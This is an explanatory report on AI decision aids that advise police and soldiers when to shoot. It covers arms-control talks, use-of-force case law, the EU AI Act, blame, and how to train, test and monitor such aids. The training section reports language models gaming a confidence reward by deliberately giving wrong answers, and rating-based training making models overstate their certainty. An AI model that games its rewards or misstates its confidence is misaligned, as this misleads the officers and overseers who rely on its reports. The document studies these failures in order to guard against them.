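More than 50 states have endorsed a political declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023. It covers decision support and calls for training to reduce automation bias. It isn't binding, and it doesn't favour aids that describe the situation over aids that issue commands.

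### The Geneva talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal.

Most states wanted the convention's review conference, which ended on 21 November 2026, to launch negotiations on a binding agreement. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal weakened during the last night. Under the text at about 2 a.m., experts would "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to those words. By 3:30, the text no longer mentioned prohibitions or restrictions, and experts were to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

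Jurist, a legal news service, reports that the experts will do this work in 2027 and 2028 and that states will decide only after the drafting whether the result should be binding. The United States favoured voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already governs the technology. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. The Swiss government called the outcome a "significant step forward", but the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

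The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the convention's group of governmental experts (GGE on LAWS), covers weapon systems that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. On a plain reading, it excludes decision aids, because a soldier who pulls the trigger after a display reads "fire" has intervened. It probably covers a weapon with an automatic mode, even when the crew has switched that mode off, because the definition depends on what the system can do.

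This gives armies a way around any future rules. A state could modify a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself so that it fires only when a soldier presses a button on command. The weapon would no longer meet the definition, even if the soldier had too little time and information to prevent any of the machine's mistakes.

The draft would also require states to reduce automation bias and provide "understandable human-machine interfaces". Both requirements would suit decision aids, but they apply only to weapons that can attack without an operator's intervention. The draft also does not specify what makes an interface understandable. These requirements may be dropped, since the experts' September 2026 report was, in Løvold's words, "heavily watered-down".

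Another open question is when a person has to exercise control. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records a discussion of whether control can be indirect, for example exercised before the weapon selects a target. If states accept that it can, an army could argue that its commanders exercise control over "fire" when they approve the threshold, months before a soldier sees the word.

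### Police use of force

American courts judge police force under the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable seizures. In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), the Supreme Court held that judges must take the perspective of a reasonable officer on the scene, without the benefit of hindsight. They consider how serious the suspected crime was, whether the person posed an immediate threat, and whether the person was resisting or fleeing. They must also allow for the "split-second judgments" that officers often have to make.

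The command "fire" gives an officer no information about those factors, while "handgun, coming up" is directly relevant to the threat. An officer who shot because of a command would need to show that obeying it was reasonable, which would presumably depend on what the officer knew about the aid's reliability and what the officer could see of the man.

In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously held that courts judging a police shooting must consider all the relevant circumstances, including earlier events. A Texas officer had stopped Ashtian Barnes after a radio alert about unpaid tolls linked to the car. When the car began to move, the officer jumped onto its doorsill and shot Barnes dead. The lower courts had considered only the roughly two seconds before the shooting, when the officer was clinging to the moving car.

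A court could therefore examine a gun alert issued ten minutes before a shooting, including what the alert left out and whether anyone had time to check it. The Supreme Court did not decide how to treat an officer who helps create the danger, so it is unclear how much weight a court would give an officer's decision to rush in on a weak alert.

Neither case involved advice from a machine. Denise Green's lawsuit over the San Francisco plate-reader error comes closer. In 2014, a federal appeals court ruled that a jury could find both the stop and the force unreasonable, partly because the sergeant had not confirmed the plate. The sergeant could have done so because the machine gave a plate number rather than just an instruction to stop the car, which would have left nothing to check.

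British police use the National Decision Model, a five-step cycle around a code of ethics. It has no rule on machine advice, but the five outputs from the earlier handgun example would enter the cycle at different steps.

| Step | Output that enters here |
|---|---|
| Gather information | "Handgun, 70%" or "possible handgun, right hand" |
| Assess the threat and form a working strategy | "Threat: high" |
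| Consider powers and policy | – |
| Identify options | "Recommend engage" |
| Act, then review | "Fire" |

An experienced officer may go through these steps almost instantly, and nobody expects officers to recite them during an armed confrontation. But an officer who acts on "fire" alone skips every step before the last. The aid has no output for the step of considering powers and policy, which includes asking whether the law permits the shot, so the officer must do that unaided whatever the display shows.

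Under English criminal law, a court also first establishes what the officer honestly believed was happening, even if the belief was mistaken. It then considers whether the force was reasonable in the circumstances the officer believed existed. A false report of a handgun could support an honest belief that a man was armed. The instruction "Fire" contains no such factual claim, so the officer would have to explain what danger they took it to mean.

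The European Court of Human Rights has come closest to ruling on the form of advice, in a case that did not involve AI. In March 1988, British soldiers in Gibraltar shot dead three members of the Irish Republican Army. The soldiers had been briefed that the three certainly had a car bomb they could set off by remote control. The three were unarmed and the car contained no bomb, although police later found explosives in another car in Spain.

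In *McCann and Others v. the United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the soldiers honestly believed they had to shoot, but found by ten votes to nine that Britain had violated the right to life in how it controlled the operation. One reason was that the authorities had passed on "working hypotheses" to the soldiers as certainties, which made lethal force almost unavoidable. By this reasoning, a police force could be at fault if its system displayed "handgun" for a score of 0.70. Displaying "fire" would be even harder to defend, because the officer would not be told that the system had detected a possible handgun or that the detection was uncertain.

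### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is the only binding law discussed here that names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. Article 14 requires the makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stay aware of automation bias.

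Article 14's clause on automation bias covers systems that provide "information or recommendations", so the drafters saw a danger in both forms and did not choose between them. Holbrook's drone experiment supports that caution, because participants often deferred to a robot that only described targets. But Article 14 also requires that people be able to interpret the output correctly and override it, which counts against a bare "fire" in a two-second encounter. An officer can hardly interpret that output correctly without evidence, and has little or no time to override it.

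The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing a person's risk of offending and setting priorities for emergency dispatch, so it probably covers some threat-score and dispatch tools. A camera that only recognises guns is not clearly on the list, because it does not identify or profile anyone. Article 14 might therefore not apply to a detector like the one that failed at Kenwood if a European school installed it.

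These requirements were due to apply from August 2026. Amendments agreed in 2026 delay them until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including policing, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery.

The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An army's targeting software therefore need not comply with Article 14, the clearest rule on automation bias in any AI law, even though military personnel are the people most likely to receive AI advice to kill. The exclusion would no longer apply if a police force began using the same software.

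### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in 2019 that people who operate automated systems can become a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the person nearest to a failed system absorbs the blame, despite having had little control, and this protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators thought the valve was closed because its light in the control room had gone out. This showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Much of the blame fell on the operators. Since the light was a status display, the example shows that descriptive displays can also leave operators blamed for a poor design.

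A command creates the same risk more simply. If an officer obeys a false "fire", the officer is the one who pulled the trigger, and the manufacturer can point out that its product only gives advice. If the officer ignores a correct "fire" and a colleague dies, the officer is on record as having disregarded a warning. The officer can take the blame in either case, despite having had no way to tell the false command from the correct one.

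Defenders of personal responsibility reply that a trained operator who can refuse remains responsible. The law already expects soldiers to refuse clearly unlawful orders from human superiors, so excusing them for obeying a machine, which has no authority over anyone, would be strange. They add that operators who could always blame the aid would have less reason to check it. For autonomous weapons, the GGE on LAWS draft similarly holds that responsibility cannot pass to machines.

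This reply is right about an operator who has evidence, time and real permission to refuse, but it is much weaker if any of these is missing. The law on superior orders illustrates this. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, an order can excuse a subordinate who commits a war crime only if the subordinate had a legal duty to obey and did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful.

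A display is not a superior, but a commander could order a unit to shoot whenever the display reads "fire". A soldier under that order might meet all three conditions if the target turned out to be a civilian, because nothing on the display would have revealed the mistake. Responsibility would then rest mainly with the commander and with whoever approved the aid. They are also the most likely to satisfy the tracing condition, since they can study the system's error rates beforehand.

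A description such as "Possible fighter, 60%, child beside him" would give the soldier grounds to refuse to shoot and make shooting harder to justify. The soldier would be better informed but also more answerable, and that added accountability is fair only if the soldier had time to read the message. If the warning about the child appeared a third of a second before the shot, a record of the words alone would make the soldier look reckless, so investigators would also need to know when each message appeared.

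## Training and testing the system and its users

Before the aid goes into use, someone has to make sure that the operator will have evidence, time and a real chance to refuse. This work starts with the words the aid can display.

### A written list of outputs

A designer can fix those words in a specification that lists every permitted output and the conditions for it. A specification for a headset that may only give descriptions might look like this, with invented cut-offs.

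| Output | When the headset displays it |
|---|---|
| "handgun?" | The probability of a handgun is at least 0.60 |
| "phone" | The probability of a phone is at least 0.95 |
| "view blocked" | The camera can't see the hands |
| "cannot tell" | In every other case, or when the image is unlike the test images |

"Phone" has the higher cut-off because a false "phone" could get an officer killed. Testers can also check the system's messages against the list, and any message not on it counts as a failure.

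A language model can depart from the list because it composes its own sentences. This can't happen with a detector that only produces scores, since ordinary software turns those scores into words. The safest arrangement is to have the model choose an item from the list and have separate software replace any other output with "cannot tell", but that software can't detect when the model has chosen the wrong item.

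### Why approval makes models sound certain

Developers often train language models on human ratings. People pick the better of two answers, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that this process teaches models to assert things confidently. Raters often prefer a confident, slightly wrong answer to a hedged, accurate one, because the confident answer looks more complete. Even a weak preference can have this effect, since training keeps pushing the model towards whatever scores higher.

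*I-CALM* (2026), a paper on getting models to decline questions, cites studies in which training on human feedback made models overstate their confidence in words. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) compared two kinds of confidence in four models. The models' stated confidence differed from their accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, while the gap was 3 to 11 points for confidence calculated from their internal probabilities and then corrected.

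Ratings from police officers would probably have the same effect. An officer reviewing a shift may well give a low rating to an aid that kept displaying "cannot tell", even if the images were unclear. Developers should therefore reward the model based on what each object turned out to be, and leave user approval out of training.

### Rewards for admitting doubt

One suitable reward uses the Brier score as a penalty. The score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a gun counts as 1 and anything else as 0. Suppose 70% of the objects that look like the one in the man's hand are guns. Stating 70% gives an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Stating 90% gives 0.25, and stating 100% gives 0.30, so the accurate figure has the lowest penalty.

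A developer can also make wrong answers costly and let the model abstain, as *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) proposes. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "cannot tell" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs λ points. Answering then pays on average only when the probability p of being right satisfies

p > λ / (1 + λ).

With no penalty for wrong answers, guessing always improves the model's expected score. With a penalty of 9, answering improves it only when the model's confidence is above 0.90. This threshold has the same form as the one for shooting, but it determines when the model gives an answer. A very high penalty would make the aid safe but useless, because it would almost never give an answer.

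Training a model to state its confidence can make its answers less accurate if the reward is badly designed. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) trained language models to improve their answers and their stated confidence together. Under poor reward schemes, the models gamed the confidence reward and lost accuracy, mainly on harder questions. Under the Brier score, for example, a model can lower its penalty by giving a wrong answer on purpose. If it has a 50% chance of being right, attempts the question and states 50% confidence, its average penalty is 0.25. If it gives an answer that is certainly wrong and states 0% confidence, its penalty is zero. A gun detector can't game the score this way if the developer fixes the question as "is this a handgun?" and the model supplies only the probability.

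*I-CALM* cites recent evidence that models can answer even when their own stated confidence suggests they should abstain. Separate software should therefore apply the confidence cut-off below which the system outputs "cannot tell".

### Urgent and leading questions

Another weakness of an aid that officers can talk to is that the question can influence the answer. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026), people made a ranking for a survival scenario and then consulted an AI assistant. When more of a person's own mistakes reappeared in the assistant's advice, the advice was worse, and so was the person's final ranking. An officer who asks "That's a gun, right?" could likewise hear their own guess repeated as if it were a second opinion.

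Testers can measure this by asking about each of 1,000 images in four ways: "What is he holding?", "Quick, do I shoot?", "That's a gun, isn't it?" and "It's only a phone, isn't it?" The output should be the same for all four questions because the image is the same. Testers would count the images for which the question changed the output, and the messages that were not on the list. They would need to repeat the test after each update to the model.

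### Practice with an aid that fails

A user who has seen an aid fail checks it more carefully. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, had 88 engineering students run a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, 4.5% of the students who had already seen it fail accepted the diagnosis, compared with 20.4% of those who had not.

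The effect lasted throughout the session. Over four 30-minute blocks, students who had experienced an early failure checked 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify a correct diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for the others. They kept checking even as their trust in the aid recovered.

Checking the readings did not always prevent mistakes. Of the 11 students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading that contradicted it, and four of those five could not correctly recall what they had seen. An officer can likewise look at a hand without taking in what it holds. Instructors could counter this by having officers name the object aloud when an exercise allows time.

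Practice with one kind of failure doesn't protect against another. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey warned 24 students that a fault-diagnosis aid could fail. Half of them also practised with an aid that missed two faults out of ten. When the aid first missed a fault in the test, 80% of those who had only been warned overlooked it, compared with 18% of those who had practised. But when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of all the students followed it, and practice made no difference. Officers who have trained with a headset that misses guns might therefore watch hands more carefully when it is silent, but still believe a false "handgun?" alert.

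Practice with an aid that is always right may do harm. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes radiologists who first saw 10 correct suggestions about mammograms, meant to establish the supposed AI's credibility. When the advice was then wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. A sales demonstration in which a gun detector never fails would prepare officers in much the same way.

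### Warnings and accuracy figures

Warnings are easier to provide than practice but less dependable. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments on classification. Precise figures on the AI's reliability reduced mistakes in the first, and a general warning reduced them in the second. In the third, a general warning did not stop people from following wrong suggestions while they had the AI, but it made them less likely to repeat the AI's errors afterwards.

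Longer courses have limits too. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI diagnosed six written cases. Half of them got ChatGPT recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases and scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who got the unmodified recommendations. The course wasn't enough to prevent the errors from affecting their reasoning, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

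More specific information did help another group of AI-trained physicians. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, some of the 72 participants saw the AI's general accuracy, plus a numeric rating and a traffic light for each case, both from three other models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than physicians who saw only the recommendations. The trial can't separate the effect of the general figure from that of the case ratings, and the physicians had far longer to read both than an officer would.

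*Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that making people pause over AI advice when their trust was high reduced over-reliance. Such a pause is impossible in a two-second encounter but could suit an analyst reviewing a target.

In 2010, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that training and instructions could not prevent automation bias. Manzey co-wrote both that review and the later experiment in which an early failure cut acceptance of wrong advice by about three-quarters. Even in that experiment, 4.5% of students still accepted the wrong diagnosis, so the two results are compatible. A police force can expect training to make these errors rarer, but should choose an aid and its wording assuming that some will remain.

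### Practice in refusing advice

None of these studies had armed officers practise refusing an aid's advice. The nearest evidence comes from practice at judging what a person is holding. *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force*, a review, describes a randomised experiment with 87 people, some of whom practised telling guns from harmless objects for 20 minutes with immediate feedback. They later made 0.48 errors on average, compared with 1.34 for people who had practised identifying letters.

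*Perception during use of force* tested 24 people before and after they trained against live opponents with non-lethal ammunition. Seven fired on an unarmed person before the training, and none did afterwards. The study had no control group, so familiarity with the test could explain some of the improvement. More abstract exercises look less promising. *Can cognitive training capitalise on near transfer effects?* found only limited evidence that online practice at ignoring distractions carried over to other tasks.

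A refusal drill should therefore resemble the real decision. The aid could be wrong at random in one run out of ten, sometimes reporting a phone as a gun and sometimes the reverse. Officers would see the object again immediately afterwards.

The other nine runs matter as much, because a drill that penalised officers only for following advice could teach them to reject all of it. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a study in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real targeting aid. Participants were strongly averse to the algorithm's advice, especially when a strike risked high collateral damage, and explanations reduced that aversion. Some reluctance to bomb civilians on a machine's advice is welcome, but instructors should still score refusals of good advice as errors.

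General training and experience can't replace this practice. In *A Reasonable Officer*, a realistic scenario included a man with a knife who was threatening only himself. The odds that an officer shot him rose by 37% with each higher level of training and by 12% with each year of service.

### How long training lasts

The experiments on failing aids measured effects over hours, but an officer might wear a headset for years. *Shoot or Don't Shoot?* found that attention training improved police cadets' decisions, but it did not include a follow-up test. It suggests adding one after about four weeks.

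*Verification Learning Theory* (2026) cites research showing that performance during practice does not reliably predict what people retain, and that easy practice can teach less than hard practice. In *Considering Objective and Subjective Measures for Police Use of Force Evaluation*, Di Nota, Chan and colleagues (2021) followed 57 Canadian officers after a four-day course. Instructors' scores for how well the officers grasped the situation rose from 65.8% to 80.2%, but fell to 67.5% after six months, then reached 88.7% after 18 months. The late rise is hard to interpret because many officers missed some follow-up tests. A force introducing an aid could retest whether officers refuse wrong advice after one, six and twelve months, and schedule refresher training according to the results.

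### Testing the person with the aid

The error rate that matters is that of the officer and the aid together. Suppose detector A mistakes 1% of phones for guns, and its wording leads officers to shoot after half of those mistakes. Among 10,000 men drawing phones, officers would shoot 50. Detector B mistakes 2% of phones for guns, but its wording leads officers to shoot after only a tenth of those mistakes, so they would shoot 20. A laboratory that tested the detectors alone would recommend A, even though officers using it would shoot more of these men.

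An experiment could measure the effect of wording by showing trained officers filmed encounters in a simulator, in each of which a man draws a handgun or a phone. The researchers would randomly assign the officers to four groups and train each group with its own display until the officers responded fluently.

| Group | Message when the aid detects a gun | Message when the aid detects a phone |
|---|---|---|
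| No aid | – | – |
| Description | "handgun" | "phone" |
| Probability | "handgun, 90%" | "handgun, 10%" |
| Directive | "fire" | "hold fire" |

Each message would sometimes be right and sometimes wrong, and in some encounters the aid would give no message. Officers may read silence as permission, so it needs to be tested separately from having no aid. The man's hand would move either one second or five seconds after the message, to vary the deadline. Every group would see the same films and the same mistakes, so the groups would differ only in how the messages were worded.

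The West Point experiment by Kahn and colleagues combined right, wrong and absent advice with a deadline, but it did not compare advice phrased as a description with advice phrased as a command. The advice was also wrong too often to earn much trust. The simulator should use an aid that is right nine times out of ten, because officers would learn to trust it.

The evidence on wording is mixed enough to justify the expense. In another of Manzey's experiments, people accepted a wrong diagnosis about equally often whether the aid gave only the diagnosis, also recommended actions, or carried out those actions once the user approved. This conflicts with the icing and air-defence results, but the experiment had only 56 students in four groups and could easily have missed a difference.

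### What to measure

The main measure is how often officers shoot a man with a phone after a wrong message. The researchers should also count missed threats, meaning armed attackers whom officers fail to shoot in time, and separate those that follow a wrong "phone" message from those that follow no message. They would time each shot from the moment the object becomes visible, but a fast average is an improvement only if wrongful shots haven't risen.

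Two further measures separate better judgement from greater readiness to shoot. Let H be the share of armed men that officers shoot and F the share of unarmed men. The function z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. Sensitivity, or how well officers tell the two apart, is

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

and response bias is

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2.

A negative c means that officers lean towards shooting. Suppose officers without an aid shoot 90% of armed men and 30% of unarmed men, which gives d′ = 1.81 and c = −0.38. With a command display, they shoot 97% and 50%, which gives d′ = 1.88 and c = −0.94. The command saves some officers' lives, but almost entirely by making officers more willing to shoot.

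Researchers can easily mistake greater compliance with an AI for better judgment of its advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that richer displays raised "appropriate reliance", the share of trials in which people followed right advice or rejected wrong advice, from 61.8% to 66.9%. The improvement came only from people following the AI more, and they were no better at telling its good advice from its bad. The AI was right on 75% of trials, so someone who always followed it would have scored 75%, higher than every group. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, reports mixed results from attempts to improve reliance and notes that researchers often ignore task difficulty.

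Shooting tests need to be hard enough to show improvement. Di Nota's officers made 94.7% to 99.1% of their lethal-force decisions correctly throughout the 18 months, so their pass-or-fail scores had almost no room to rise. In *Blended police firearms training improves performance in shoot/don't shoot scenarios*, both groups of cadets also performed close to the maximum. In the harder scenario used in *A Reasonable Officer*, 27.9% of officers made at least one lethal-force error, and about a fifth of all officers shot a bystander who was filming with a phone.

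### How many officers

Researchers commonly plan for 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, and 5% significance, a 5% chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist. For two rates p₁ and p₂, the number of people in each group is then about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

| Rates of wrongful shooting to tell apart | Officers per group |
|---|---|
| 62% and 28% | about 30 |
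| 20% and 10% | about 196 |
| 6% and 3% | about 745 |

The first pair of rates comes from Taylor's dispatch experiment, whose groups of about 50 officers were large enough to detect such a big difference. If the true rates had been 40% and 28%, an experiment of that size would have detected the difference only about a quarter of the time. Detecting the difference in the last row would require almost 3,000 officers across the four wording groups, more than most police forces employ.

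Repeated trials with one officer add less information than trials with new officers, because one person's responses are correlated. If the correlation is 0.3, ten trials with one officer give as much information as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) = 2.7 independent trials, so the last row would still require about 275 officers per group. People also respond differently once they have seen the aid fail. In Bahner's experiment, the group that had only a warning overlooked 80% of first misses but 22% of second ones. The cleanest result therefore comes from the first wrong message an officer sees in the test, so each officer can supply only one such result.

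If a test produces no wrongful shots in 300 independent trials, the true rate could still be near 1%. At a true rate of 1%, the chance of such a result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. At that rate, officers who received 1,000 false gun messages in similar encounters would shoot about ten harmless people. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% with the same confidence would take about 3,000 trials.

### What a simulator misses

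Nobody can die in a simulator, so tests there may not show how officers would respond to an aid when afraid. Fear might make them obey it more or ignore it. Officers in a test also know that something is about to happen, whereas most patrol calls involve no gun.

Boredom and habit are even harder to reproduce. Manzey and colleagues note that automation bias usually develops over months or years, while researchers have to produce it in the laboratory within hours. A force could approximate real conditions more closely by letting officers train with the aid for several weeks and inserting a single false message on an unannounced day. This must be done only with training weapons.

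A simulator with one officer and one screen also leaves out everyone who handles an alert before it reaches the officer. To test the whole chain, a police force could send 100 staged alerts through the camera company, the school, the dispatcher and the radio to an officer in a classroom, who would write down what came through. Some of the images would be ambiguous, and reviewers would cancel half the alerts after a minute. The results would show how often the officer learned that a camera had raised the alarm, that the object was only a possible gun, and that someone had cancelled the alert. If each of four people passed on the word "possible" 90% of the time, it would reach the officer in 0.9⁴, or 66%, of cases.

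### Official test guidance

DoD (2024), the US defence department's manual on operational testing of AI, requires testers to evaluate the AI model, the "human-machine team" and the system as a whole. They must examine how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, and whether users notice unexpected behaviour in time to prevent harm. They must also use some test data that the developers have never seen. The manual's list of human-machine measures doesn't include comparing one wording with another.

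The manual also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature. It would therefore not cover a talking aid built on a language model, even though such an aid needs tests of its wording more than a simple detector does. DoD's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook for testing during development, calls tests of "calibrated trust" critical. DoD's later *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) says the department's measures of how people work with autonomous systems are "not yet comprehensive or mature".

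British police guidance is stronger on local conditions. The College of Policing's *Validation and verification* tells forces to test every machine-learning tool on their own data, however much it has already been tested. This is sound advice for gun detectors because cameras, lighting and base rates differ between forces. The guidance also calls for a bias audit, which for a decision aid should cover officers' responses as well as the model's errors. Even if a detector made as many mistakes about white men as about Black men, officers might believe more of its mistakes about Black men.

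Britain is also setting up PoliceAI, a national centre hosted by the College. Digital Watch's *UK to launch national centre for AI in policing* reports that the government wants "robust algorithmic assessments before deployment" and clear accountability for how police use AI outputs. Someone who assessed only the algorithms would not have chosen correctly between detectors A and B.

### Logs, reviews and withdrawal

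Once an aid is in use, its log should record the exact words displayed, when they appeared and disappeared, the score that produced them, the image and the version of the model. It should also record faults and periods when the aid displayed nothing, so that investigators can tell whether it found no weapon or its camera had failed. Someone other than the maker should hold a copy of the log.

Shootings alone would give reviewers very few cases to learn from, so they should also count the times officers drew a gun, pointed it or handcuffed someone after a false alert. When the aid misses a gun, there is no alert to review, so reviewers would have to start from reports of guns that officers found and check what the aid had displayed. The College of Policing's *Impact evaluation* advises forces to measure the benefits they hoped for, such as saved time or fewer errors, while continuing to monitor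 the risks. If officers with the aid are no faster or more accurate than officers without it, even a small number of false alarms is a reason to stop using the aid.

The American manual requires a monitoring plan, criteria that trigger new tests and support for returning to an earlier version or a "safer mode" when problems occur. A police force or army could make those criteria specific before the first day of use, when it has less to lose by being strict. It might withdraw the aid after

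- any message that is not on the permitted list,
- any change to the model or its wording without a new test,
- a shooting that followed a false message, until investigators have explained it,
- missing or altered logs,
- or a rise in wrongful shots at the yearly refusal test.

Calibration tests need a numerical limit on error. If the scores are accurate, about 180 of 200 objects that the aid scored at 90% should be guns, and chance variation would usually leave the number between 172 and 188. If only 165 were guns, the scores would be too high, and the force should take them off the display until the maker had corrected them. A small force might need years to collect 200 such cases, so forces using the same aid would have to pool their records.

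The College of Policing's *Ongoing monitoring* stresses that a force's safeguards do not release officers from their own responsibilities. A force that withdraws an aid has a duty, in turn, to train its officers without it before they go back on patrol.
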